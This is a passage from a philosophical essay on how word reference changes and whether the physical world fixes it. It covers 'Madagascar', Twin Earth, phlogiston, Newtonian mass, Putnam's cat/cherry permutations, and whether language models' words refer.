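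Devitt also holds that the reference is indeterminate for a period before it changes. To see how this could happen, suppose that "Madagascar" starts with 600 groundings in the mainland, and that sailors then add ten in the island every year while nobody adds any in the mainland. Suppose also that a name determinately refers to something only if at least two-thirds of its groundings are in that thing.

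| Years since the first island grounding | Mainland groundings | Island groundings | Island's share | "Madagascar" refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 0% | the mainland |
| 30 | 600 | 300 | 33% | the mainland, just |
| 60 | 600 | 600 | 50% | neither determinately |
| 120 | 600 | 1,200 | 67% | the island |

If there are *M* old groundings, the indeterminate stage begins when the number of new ones passes *M*/2 and ends when it reaches 2*M*. Here the stage lasts 90 years. During that time "Madagascar is an island" would be neither true nor false, because it is true of one candidate and false of the other. "Madagascar lies south of Arabia" would be true, because it is true of both.

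The numbers are invented, and Michaelson's main complaint is that this kind of theory gives no basis for choosing them. If an old grounding counts for only half as much as a new one, the indeterminate stage runs from year 15 to year 60, but the theory doesn't specify how large the discount should be. He also dislikes the implication that sailors could live on the island, use its name to arrange their work there, and still be saying false things about part of the mainland.

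Michaelson proposes that later events can help determine whether an utterance was a slip or the start of a new practice. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because of what later musicians did. Similarly, the first sailor to call the island "Madagascar" named it without meaning to, because other people went on using the name that way. Michaelson prefers to say that the sailor was taking part in both the old practice and the new one. This account avoids counting groundings but leaves open when the old practice ended.

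All these replies make reference depend on what speakers go on to do with a name, as well as on its origin. They therefore fit the reference premise, that reference follows what the use of a word tracks, better than "water" did. But they don't make reference follow the *best* categories. As Michaelson notes, if the wind had taken Dias somewhere else, another large island, perhaps Ngazidja in the Comoros, might now be called Madagascar. Correction by the world also doesn't determine which way to resolve a mismatch. When a map shows Madagascar as an island and the name belongs to the mainland, people can make the map accurate either by correcting it or by letting the name move.

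### The traveller who doesn't know he has moved

The philosopher Tyler Burge raised a similar question in 1988 about people who are switched between Earth and a planet like Putnam's Twin Earth, where "water" refers to XYZ. Suppose someone moves a sleeping man there and he never finds out. When he asks for water on his first morning, he presumably still means H₂O. After he has spent many years drinking, washing in and talking about XYZ, his word seems to refer to XYZ. Philosophers call this slow switching.

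Counting groundings gives a rough estimate of how long the change takes. If the man is thirty and has added one grounding for every day of his life, his word becomes indeterminate after 15 years on Twin Earth and refers to XYZ only after 60. That seems too slow, so a defender of Devitt's view would probably want to discount the old groundings. The man also talks to his new neighbours and relies on their experts, which might change his reference sooner. Michaelson removes this influence by imagining a hermit, Olop, who falls asleep in Madagascar and wakes up in an exact duplicate of it on Twin Earth. The usual judgment, following Burge, is that Olop takes quite some time to stop referring to the old island.

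Neither man's predictions fail, since XYZ quenches thirst and the duplicate island has a hill wherever Olop expects one. If the reference of their words changes anyway, the physical world has changed it without giving the men any reason to correct what they said. The feedback premise therefore describes only one of the ways the physical world can affect reference.

### The aeroplane and the bird

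A name like "Madagascar" has one bearer, whereas the single-target premise concerns categories. Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) tests the premise more directly. Wilson imagines an isolated island whose people speak a form of English and have never seen an aircraft. In one version, they first see an aeroplane coming down from the sky, call it a great silver bird, and from then on count aeroplanes as birds. In the other, the aeroplane crashes unseen in the forest. The islanders later find the wreck with the crew living around it and call it a great silver house. When they eventually learn that such things fly, they don't count them as birds.

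The islanders begin both versions with the same language, habits and beliefs. In each version they think they are using "bird" as they always have, and no earlier fact about the word seems to show that either group is mistaken. Yet "bird" ends up applying to aeroplanes in one version and not in the other, only because of how the islanders first encountered one.

This counts against the single-target premise because correction toward a single target should lead to the same place whatever order the evidence comes in, just as the average of a hundred measurements is the same in any order. The islanders' word behaves more like an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is certain to settle, but it can do so anywhere between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely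 at the start. Early draws have a lasting effect because each one makes its colour more likely to be drawn again. If each use of a word likewise makes similar uses more likely, its meaning can become perfectly stable even though it could have settled on a different one.

Further experience need not lead the two groups of islanders to use "bird" in the same way. Both can learn that aeroplanes have engines and do not lay eggs, and the group that calls them birds can speak of "feathered birds" when the difference matters. Real languages differ in similar ways. Russian speakers use the verb *plyt'* for both swimmers and ships, while English speakers do not say that ships swim. This difference does not make either group worse at navigation.

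A defender of the single target can answer that "bird" was a natural kind term all along. Its samples were feathered animals, so aeroplanes never belonged to its extension, and the islanders who called them birds made a mistake that biology could reveal. This answer works if the islanders wanted "bird" to apply to whatever shared the inner nature of their samples. If they mainly wanted a word for large things that fly, biology would give them no reason to stop calling aeroplanes birds. We can't tell from the story which they wanted, and they may never have had to choose. Wilson's case is therefore weak evidence against the claim about words such as "gold", whose users do seem to want the word to apply to whatever has a certain hidden structure. It is stronger evidence against the claim that *every* word for things in the physical world has a single target.

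### Do a language model's words refer?

The same questions arise about large language models, which are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with Madagascar or water. But if a word's reference passes from one speaker to the next, the model's words might get their reference from the people who wrote the text.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this possibility with two cases. In one, ants trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. In the other, Luke, a logic student whose only information about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence, texts the same words. The ants' pattern refers to nobody, while Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back to him, even though Luke's one substantial belief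 about Peano is true only of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training text has such a history too, and this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

They do not claim to have proved it. A model would have to belong to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and perhaps to have an implicit intention to use words as that community does. They leave open whether models have such intentions, but warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without knowing what reference is.

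In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies that a word's history cannot by itself explain its reference, even for human speakers. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because only H₂O was present when English speakers used the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to *oxygen*, because wherever there was H₂O there was oxygen. An appeal to ordinary speakers' deference to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", would still have to explain which of the chemists' uses people defer to. Chemists also use "water" loosely when they ask for a drink, and even in the laboratory they mean different things by it in a warm bath and in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

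Ostertag adds that Kripke's chains depend on speakers' intentions to preserve reference. He accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference, nothing in principle stops models' words from referring. He doubts that either condition holds. His objection works against the claim that history is enough for reference, but Mandelkern and Linzen had already left the question of intentions open, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

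"Madagascar" raises a further difficulty, because a chain can lead back to the wrong place. If a model inherited the reference of the first link, its word "Madagascar" would refer to part of the African mainland. On Evans's account, the word would correctly refer to the island, because nearly all the information about Madagascar in modern text ultimately comes from there.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think a model needs a causal history of its own that meets two conditions. First, its internal states must carry information about things in the world. Text can supply this information indirectly, much as most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them. Second, training must have selected those states *because* they carry that information. This gives the states a function, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because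 pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. A state with a function can fail to perform it, and so can misrepresent the world.

Their main evidence for selection is the further training in which developers reward a model for accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world as well as on patterns in text, so this training favours states that track the facts. More tentatively, they argue that predicting text may be enough in some narrow domains. For example, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they changed one of the opponent's pieces in that representation to the player's own, the network's predictions changed to match.

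On this view, a model whose numerical settings matched those of a trained model by chance would produce the same sentences but refer to nothing, because training had not selected any of its states. A model's states need a history of success and failure to refer, so the feedback premise matters more here than it did for "water".

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that prediction training gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that further training then directs those states toward human *beliefs*. If everyone who rated a model's answers thought that Peano had proved the incompleteness theorem, training would reward the model for agreeing with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of tracking the facts even if it often fails. But to show that it has this function, they need cases in which the raters are wrong and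 training still favours the facts. Rewarding a model for writing a program that runs correctly is a more promising case, because whether the program runs correctly does not depend on what a rater believes.

In a later essay, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider whether a model's states might represent the world but divide it in ways that match no human concept. The model's word "bird" could then have two references, one inherited from the people who wrote its training text and one that comes from the internal state that produced the word. The model would be in much the same position as Michaelson's sailor, who took part in two naming practices at once.

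## "Phlogiston" and "mass": scientific words when theories are replaced

Scientists make precise predictions, build instruments to check them and argue over the failures, which the sailors who moved the name "Madagascar" were not doing when they used it. Failed predictions should therefore correct scientists' vocabulary more than anyone else's. If the convergence argument works anywhere, it should work for words such as "oxygen", "heat" and "mass".

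### From success to reference

In the 1970s Putnam and another American philosopher, Richard Boyd, defended a view close to the convergence claim for scientific words. They held that the laws of a mature science are typically approximately true and that its terms typically refer. They also held that a new theory should keep the laws of the old one as a limiting case. For example, Einstein's mechanics gives almost the same answers as Newton's at low speeds. Laudan (1981) called this position convergent realism and attacked it in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*.

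Putnam's main argument was that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that theories about electrons predict so much so well. He thought that Niels Bohr's "electron", John Dalton's "atom" and Newton's "mass" all referred, despite the scientists' false beliefs about what they were describing, but that "phlogiston" and "ether" did not.

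Laudan reconstructs the part of the argument that concerns reference as follows:

1. Theories in the mature sciences are successful. They predict correctly, they explain a wide range of things, and people can use them to intervene in nature.
2. If a theory is successful, we can reasonably infer that its central terms refer.
3. So the central terms of the mature sciences refer.

He accepts the first step but disputes the second. The convergence argument relies on a similar inference, because scientists can correct their theories only by seeing whether their predictions and actions succeed or fail. If a theory can pass its tests for decades while its central word refers to nothing, then such correction does not guarantee that a word refers to anything.

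Laudan's main examples are fluids and ethers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Chemists such as Antoine Lavoisier thought heat was a fluid, caloric, and used this idea to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions. Physicists thought light travelled as waves in an invisible medium, the optical ether, much as sound travels in air, and used the ether to explain reflection, refraction and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that a round disc should cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists now believe that neither caloric nor the ether exists.

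Theories whose terms do refer to real things can also fail for a long time. The atomic theory in chemistry did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was unsuccessful for about thirty years.

A realist could claim only that *some* of a successful theory's central terms refer. Laudan replies that realists would then have no reason to require new theories to preserve the reference of old terms, because they would not know which ones to preserve. A realist could also attribute the failures to immature sciences. But if a science counts as mature only once its later theories preserve what its earlier ones referred to, convergence in mature sciences is true by definition.

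Laudan's examples show that success does not guarantee reference, but success could still be good evidence for it. Suppose that the central terms refer in 10 of 100 theories, and that 9 of these 10 theories succeed, as do 9 of the other 90. Learning that a theory is successful then raises the probability that its central terms refer from 10 to 50 percent, even though a historian could list nine successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

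A defender of convergence can add that physicists eventually gave up caloric and the ether. This supports the feedback premise, but it does not quite fit the convergence argument, which implies that "caloric" should have come to refer to the motion of particles, which physicists now use to explain heat. Instead, physicists stopped using "caloric" and described the motion in other words.

### Priestley's jar of gas

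Eighteenth-century chemists thought that anything flammable contains a substance, phlogiston, which it gives off when it burns. On their theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air has taken up as much phlogiston as it can hold.

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected the gas it gave off. He judged the gas "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. Priestley reasoned that a gas in which things burned so well must contain no phlogiston and could therefore absorb a great deal of it. He named the gas "dephlogisticated air". Chemists today would say that the gas was oxygen, and that a burning candle combines with oxygen and gives off no phlogiston.

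It is hard to decide what "dephlogisticated air" referred to. If it referred to whatever fits "air without its phlogiston", it referred to nothing, because air never had any phlogiston. But then Priestley said nothing true when he reported that candles burned brightly in dephlogisticated air. If it referred to oxygen, his report was true, but then the phrase referred to the right gas even though he understood it through a thoroughly mistaken theory.

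The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that the reference of "dephlogisticated air" could change from one use to another. When Priestley meant the gas he had collected, he referred to oxygen. As Hao explains in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Kitcher thought that Priestley referred to nothing when he meant whatever gas fitted the theory's description. This would explain how Priestley could report real discoveries in the vocabulary of a false theory.

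Sorting the uses is difficult because Priestley did not know that the two intentions failed to pick out the same thing, and he must often have had both. Suppose he reasoned that the gas in the jar was dephlogisticated air, that dephlogisticated air contains no phlogiston, and therefore that the gas in the jar contained none. On Kitcher's proposal, the phrase may refer to oxygen in the first premise and to nothing in the second. The phrase's reference would then have changed partway through an argument that looks valid.

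"Phlogiston" raises the opposite problem. If chemists had introduced the word for whatever causes combustion, a purely causal theory would imply that it referred to oxygen, and that phlogiston exists. Putnam avoided this result with a principle of the benefit of the doubt, under which we should assume that speakers who describe something wrongly would accept reasonable corrections. Bohr would have accepted corrections to his description of the electron, and he later made some himself. But Putnam thought that no reasonable correction could turn the description of phlogiston into a description of oxygen.

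Hao objects that Putnam never explains what makes a correction reasonable. A theory's success can't be the test, because the phlogiston theory was successful too. Kitcher argues that the phlogiston theory failed on new evidence from the 1780s, but according to Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, even he grants that it initially fitted the observations about as well as Lavoisier's theory did.

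If he is right, the feedback premise describes the episode well, since experiments did correct the chemists. But the experiments did not determine which words would survive. Lavoisier coined "oxygen" from Greek words meaning "acid-former" because he wrongly thought that every acid contains it. Chemists later dropped that belief and kept the name. They could have kept "dephlogisticated air" in the same way, as a misleading name for the gas in Priestley's jar.

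### Categories that change together

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that scientists learn many of their terms in groups, so changing what one term applies to means changing others too. A child or a follower of Aristotle would say that a thrown stone is in forced motion and a spinning top is not. In Newtonian physics, both motions involve forces, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed does not. A student who learns this also has to learn new uses of "mass" and "weight", partly from Newton's laws.

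Kuhn challenges Putnam's claim that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750. Ice and steam are also H₂O, but Kuhn says that chemists in 1750 did not count them as water. They classified substances mainly as solids, liquids or gases, so being liquid was essential to being water. Chemists did not reorganise their categories to let one substance exist in all three states until the 1780s.

We can still describe what chemists in 1750 called "water" as *liquid* H₂O. But this takes two properties, being liquid and being H₂O, and Kuhn asks why we should stop at two. The causal-historical theory was supposed to free us from having to choose which properties belong to a kind by definition, and now we have to choose again. Kuhn accepts that the theory works very well for "gold", and that "water" in ordinary use has behaved much like "gold", but his objection concerns scientists' use of "water". He concludes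 that the name of a kind keeps a fixed reference only as long as the system of categories around it lasts.

Putnam could reply that the chemists of 1750 meant "water" to cover whatever was really the same substance as their samples, and were wrong about ice. This works if they already had our notion of the same substance, but Kuhn thinks this notion was one of the things that changed. If chemists at the time thought a liquid became a different substance when it solidified, it is not obvious that they meant "water" to cover anything with the same chemical composition, whether solid, liquid or gas.

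His history shows that scientists have replaced their categories, but it doesn't show that the replacements lack a direction. Chemists who started classifying substances by composition did not go back to classifying them as solid, liquid or gas, and a defender of the single-target premise can see this as progress toward the best categories. Peirce's final opinion might still exist, but even then we could not necessarily learn from its vocabulary what a chemist meant by "water" in 1750.

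### Two quantities for one word

Kuhn applied the same reasoning to "mass" in a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*. Newtonian mass is conserved, but Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy, so he concluded that "mass" does not refer to the same thing in the two theories. Putnam, by contrast, counted Newton's "mass" as a term that refers. The American philosopher Hartry Field took a third position in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973).

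Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) allows physicists to define two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. A body's *rest mass*, *m*, is the mass it has for an observer who is at rest relative to it. All observers agree on its value. A body's *relativistic mass*, *M*, depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer:

*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. If a body with a rest mass of 1 kg passes an observer at 0.6*c*, then *v*²/*c*² is 0.36. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, and 1/0.8 is 1.25. So the body's relativistic mass for that observer is 1.25 kg.

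Some things that Newtonians said about mass are true of rest mass and others of relativistic mass:

- **Momentum equals mass times velocity.** For the body above, relativity gives a momentum of 0.75 kg × *c*. Multiplying its relativistic mass by its velocity gives the right answer (1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75), but multiplying its rest mass by its velocity gives only 0.6.
- **A body's mass is the same for every observer.** This is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.
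- **The masses of colliding bodies add up to the same total before and after.** Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kg, meet head-on at 0.6*c* and stick together, and no energy escapes. Their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg before the collision, and the combined lump has a relativistic mass of 2.5 kg. But their rest masses add up to only 2 kg before the collision, while the combined lump, which is not moving, has a rest mass of 2.5 kg.
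- **Force equals mass times acceleration.** This is not true of either quantity in general. At 0.6*c*, the force needed for a given acceleration is 1.25 times what the rest mass would suggest if it acts at right angles to the motion, and about 1.95 times (1.25³) if it acts along the motion. Petkov notes in *On Relativistic Mass* that Einstein himself defined separate "transverse" and "longitudinal" masses in 1905.

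The way Newtonians used "mass" did not make either of these two quantities the right interpretation. They accepted all four statements and had no measurements that could distinguish the quantities. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, the relativistic mass of a 1 kg body exceeds its rest mass by only about 5 millionths of a gram.

### Partial denotation

Field concluded that no fact settled which of the two quantities Newton's "mass" referred to. But it would be odd to say that it referred to nothing, because then Newtonians would never have said anything true about the masses of the planets. He proposed that "mass" *partially denoted* both quantities, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls partially referring.

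Newtonian sentences about mass then work the way Devitt says sentences about "Madagascar" worked while the name was passing from the mainland to the island. A sentence is true if it is true on both interpretations of the word, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth. | true | true | true |
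| Momentum equals mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer. | true | false | neither |
| Force always equals mass times acceleration. | false | false | false |

Sailors, however, could have discovered that they were using one name for two places, whereas Newtonians could not have discovered that "mass" was indeterminate until physicists had a better theory.

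Field later gave a related example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and near the Earth's surface the two are almost exactly proportional. Suppose a 3 kg rock is on the Moon and a 1 kg rock is on the Earth. The rock on the Moon has more mass but weighs only half as much, because gravity there is about a sixth as strong. Field says there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in the old sense. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier" was indeterminate, and Einstein then discovered the same about "more massive". Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, so some of our terms may be indeterminate without our knowing.

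This is a problem for the reference premise, because Newtonians' use of "mass" tracked rest mass and relativistic mass equally well. More experience of cannonballs and planets would not have decided between them, since it would have fit either interpretation. So we can't speak of *the* physical quantity their word had settled on.

Both candidates are physical quantities, though, and for most Newtonian purposes they are practically identical. If convergence on physical reality only means that a word ends up connected with a small group of physical quantities, "mass" is a good example. The difference matters when a goal depends on which quantity the word refers to. Suppose a Newtonian had resolved never to change a certain body's mass. He could speed the body up if "mass" meant rest mass, but not if it meant relativistic mass, which changes with speed.

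Physicists later came to prefer one of the two quantities. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that over the previous fifteen years physicists had used relativistic mass less and increasingly used "mass" for rest mass alone. He attributes this to standard practice in particle physics and to arguments about which definition was more logical and less confusing to beginners. No experiment could have decided between the definitions, because both lead to the same predictions.

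One objection to Field is that "mass" referred to rest mass all along. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, says that modern relativity has only one mass, Newton's, which does not vary with velocity. The physicist Matt Strassler warns that people who think of Einstein's theory as Newton's with relativistic mass added will make all sorts of mistakes. Rest mass also seems more natural, since it does not depend on the observer. Someone who accepts reference magnetism could conclude that this naturalness made Newton's word refer to rest mass long before anyone could have known it did. But the modern preference does not by itself show what Newton meant, and if he did mean rest mass, his statement about momentum was false.

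### Combining causes with descriptions

Laudan's paper became the standard challenge to realism, and Boyd later wrote an essay in reply. The philosopher Stathis Psillos reads Laudan's paper as using realists' own claims against them. On this reading, if our present theories are true, many past ones were false. But those past theories were successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth.

Many realists answer that the parts of past theories responsible for their success have survived. To defend convergence about reference as well, they need to explain which past terms referred to something. A purely causal account lets in too much, because nearly every phenomenon has some cause. A purely descriptive account lets in too little, because scientists nearly always get some of the description wrong. Psillos therefore combines them. According to Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively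 refer*, Psillos's account has three conditions for a term to refer to a thing:

- People introduced or use the term for whatever causes certain observed phenomena, and the thing is a cause of them.
- The thing fits the theory's core description of how that cause produces the phenomena.
- That description captures the properties of the thing that the theory's explanation cannot do without.

"Phlogiston" fails the second condition. Chemists said that phlogiston leaves a burning body, whereas oxygen combines with the body. But Psillos thinks that Maxwell's "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, since the field carries light waves at a finite speed and stores their energy, as the ether was supposed to do. If he is right, Laudan's most impressive example of a successful theory whose central term referred to nothing is mistaken.

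Rivat objects that Psillos makes successful reference too easy in this case. Maxwell's ether was mechanical and made of molecules, and the electromagnetic field is neither. If we leave these properties out of the core description, the rest may also fit quite different things, such as a space-time containing photons, the particles of light.

In other cases Psillos's conditions are too demanding. Newton described gravity as a force that acts across a distance without delay. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, gravity is the curvature of space-time, and its effects take time to spread. The descriptions are incompatible, but we still seem justified in attributing a stone's fall near the Earth to a relation between distant massive bodies. Rivat proposes asking whether scientists can specify what a term supposedly refers to within the range of conditions where their theory predicts accurately.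 This lets them judge a term's reference before anyone replaces the theory.

Hao includes the experiment itself in the description. Chemists can still isolate oxygen by Priestley's method, which is a large part of why Hao thinks Priestley referred to oxygen. Early experimenters believed that an electron always has a definite position and momentum. Physicists no longer believe this, but they still accept that the early detectors interacted with electrons. Hao does not want to reduce reference to experimental success, and so also requires the old theory to have explained something about how the experiment worked.

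Stanford (2003) calls victories of this kind "Pyrrhic". Realists can nearly always find something in a past theory that survived, but they find it by looking back from the present theory. Scientists who still believed in the ether could not have known which parts of their description to give up. This objection weakens our confidence about what our own words refer to more than it weakens the claim that they refer. On an externalist view, scientists may refer to something without being able to tell that they have.

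### Keeping hold of the phenomenon

Words for the things scientists try to explain have been more stable than words for hidden causes. McAllister (2026), in *Ontological breakthroughs and individuation of phenomena in the natural and human sciences*, argues that this stability allows scientists to change their theories so radically. An ontology is the list of things and categories a theory contains. In what McAllister calls an ontological breakthrough, scientists replace one ontology with a radically different one and still explain the same phenomena.

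In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a compass needle. André-Marie Ampère explained the effect with a law of force, and Michael Faraday later explained it with fields. Physicists did not fully integrate it into the theory of electromagnetism until the 1880s. Throughout this time anyone with a wire, a current and a needle could reproduce the effect, so everyone knew what they were disagreeing about. Similarly, when nineteenth-century doctors began attributing disease to microorganisms instead of bad air, they went on tracking much the same patterns of symptoms and infection.

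McAllister's account supports the convergence claim for words such as "heat", which physicists kept when they gave up caloric, but it gives less support for words that name the supposed causes. Kuhn could also object that scientists' ways of identifying a phenomenon sometimes change along with their theories, as when Newtonians reclassified which motions involve a force. McAllister accepts that observation depends on concepts, but he thinks scientists can identify a phenomenon before they can explain it. This is convincing for Ørsted's needle, but it does not settle what "mass" referred to, because everything Newtonians could reliably measure fitted both candidates.

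McAllister thinks that ontological breakthroughs do not happen in the human sciences, which he takes to be the disciplines that study things partly made up of meanings, such as actions, rituals and institutions. An anthropologist who describes only how bodies and water move cannot tell a purification ritual from an ordinary wash. She also has to understand what the participants think they are doing. If she replaced all those meanings with a new ontology, she could no longer identify what she had set out to explain. McAllister calls this dependence on participants' meanings a "hermeneutic tether".

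He tests the idea on attempts to break the tether. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that psychologists stop talking about mental states and study only stimuli and responses. Psychologists later brought back beliefs and intentions because they could explain only a narrow range of learning without them. Neuroscientists who study religious experience must rely on people's own descriptions to tell which experiences were religious. If they ignore those descriptions, they end up studying something more general, such as attention or emotion.

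Economists and demographers seem to be exceptions, since they measure and predict human affairs without interpreting each action. McAllister replies that they have usually changed what they study, for example to patterns in a population. This reply makes his claim hard to refute, because he can treat any successful replacement as a change of subject. A critic could argue in the same way that the chemists of the 1780s stopped studying water and started studying H₂O. McAllister can answer that those chemists could still draw a sample from the same well, whereas an anthropologist has no sample of a ritual apart from what it means to the people who perform it.

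## "Cat" and "cherry" exchanged: whether the facts can select one interpretation

Newton's "mass" had two candidate referents, which physicists could eventually tell apart because some sentences about mass are true of one quantity and false of the other. Putnam found cases where switching between rival referents changes no sentence's truth value. In 1976, soon after arguing that samples fix the reference of "water", he presented the general argument in an address, *Realism and Reason*. In 1981 he added an example in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, but every true English sentence stays true.

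### Cats, cherries and permutations

Putnam starts with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He divides possible situations into three cases and defines two new kinds of thing, cats∗ and mats∗.

| Situation | Cats∗ are | Mats∗ are |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

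In the first two cases, a cat is on a mat and a cat∗ is on a mat∗. In the third case neither is true, since no cherry sits on a quark, a particle inside protons and neutrons. So "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat∗ is on a mat∗" have the same truth value in every possible situation. Our world belongs to the first case, so here cats∗ are cherries and mats∗ are trees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains.

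A simpler method reinterprets a whole language at once. Give everything in the world a partner, so that each thing has exactly one partner and is the partner of exactly one thing. Logicians call this a permutation. Then change what the words refer to:

- A name now refers to the partner of the thing it used to refer to.
- A predicate, such as "is a cat", now applies to the partners of the things it used to apply to, and to nothing else.
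- A word for a relation, such as "on", now relates two things if it used to relate the things whose partners they are.

No sentence changes its truth value. "Tibbles is a cat" used to be true if Tibbles was among the cats. It is now true if Tibbles's partner is among the cats' partners, which happens in exactly the same circumstances because no two things share a partner. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, so it stays the same too. "Everything is a cat" is true on the new interpretation only if the cats' partners include everything, which happens only if the cats included everything.

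Suppose a world contains only two cats, Tibbles and Felix, and one cherry. Its language has one name, "Tibbles", and one predicate, "is a cat". Let Tibbles's partner be the cherry, the cherry's partner be Felix, and Felix's partner be Tibbles. "Tibbles" then refers to the cherry, and "is a cat" applies to the cherry and Tibbles.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
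| Tibbles is a cat. | true | true, because "is a cat" applies to the cherry |
| Exactly two things are cats. | true | true: the cherry and Tibbles |
| Everything is a cat. | false, because of the cherry | false, because of Felix |

The name could refer to any of the three things, and the predicate could apply to any of eight collections of them, so there are 24 possible interpretations. The two true sentences in the table rule out 18. The other six come from the six permutations of the three things, and no further sentence of this language could rule out any of these six interpretations.

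The new referents don't have to be physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* interprets three sentences about sprinters, "Bolt is Jamaican", "Powell is Jamaican" and "Gatlin is not Jamaican", as being about numbers. If "Bolt" refers to 3, "Powell" to 5 and "Gatlin" to 4, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers, all three sentences are true.

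The American philosopher David Lewis stated the general result in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, provided the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. So if reference only has to make our total theory true, that theory can hardly be false. Putnam used this result against metaphysical realists, who think that even an ideal theory might be false. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam himself did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he wrote in 2015 that truth is not the same as what we would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions, and that "Realism and Reason" had been wrong.

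### Rabbits and quus

Quine had raised a related problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an untranslated language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" might apply to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she would have to translate the local word for "same", which might mean "part of the same animal as".

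Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation holds that two translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still translate the same sentence in ways that are not equivalent. His "gavagai" example illustrates a weaker claim, that evidence about whole sentences does not settle what the words in them refer to. Quine allowed only evidence about what speakers would say and accept in various circumstances, whereas Putnam allowed a complete, ideal theory of the world. But Quine's rival interpretations are harder than Putnam's to exclude by appealing to causes. Whatever brings a speaker into contact with a rabbit also does so with its parts, but there is usually no cherry around when people say "cat".

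In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke defines a function called quus, which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If you have never added a number as large as 57, all your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. When you now say that 68 + 57 is 125, a sceptic can ask why that answer, rather than 5, agrees with what you meant by "plus" before. Kripke thinks that how you were disposed to answer does not settle this, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

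Interpreting "+" as quus changes the truth value of some sentences, including "68 + 57 = 125". A single new sum can therefore exclude quus, though other functions that differ from addition only at larger numbers will still fit. The permuted interpretation of "cat" changes no truth values, so even an infinite record of which English sentences are true would not exclude it.

If two communities used the same English sentences, one with the ordinary reference and one with the permuted reference, they would print the same textbooks, predict the same eclipses and withdraw the same claims when experiments failed. So complete agreement in prediction would not by itself fix reference. Even if Peirce's investigators all reached the final opinion, the question of what its words referred to would remain, and no failed prediction could settle it.

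### "Just more theory"

The obvious objection is that cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries do not. People who ask for a cat at an animal shelter get a cat. If reference depends on such causal links, the permuted interpretation is wrong even though it makes all the right sentences true.

Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory" because it only adds another sentence to our theory: "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to say 'cat' in the right way." The permutation reinterprets "causes" and "refers" along with every other word, so the new sentence also comes out true.

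Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood the requirement. The things an interpretation assigns to words must actually be their causes, and making a *sentence* about causation true is not enough. Similarly, a lorry owner cannot meet a legal requirement for working brakes by reinterpreting "brakes" to make the inspection report true.

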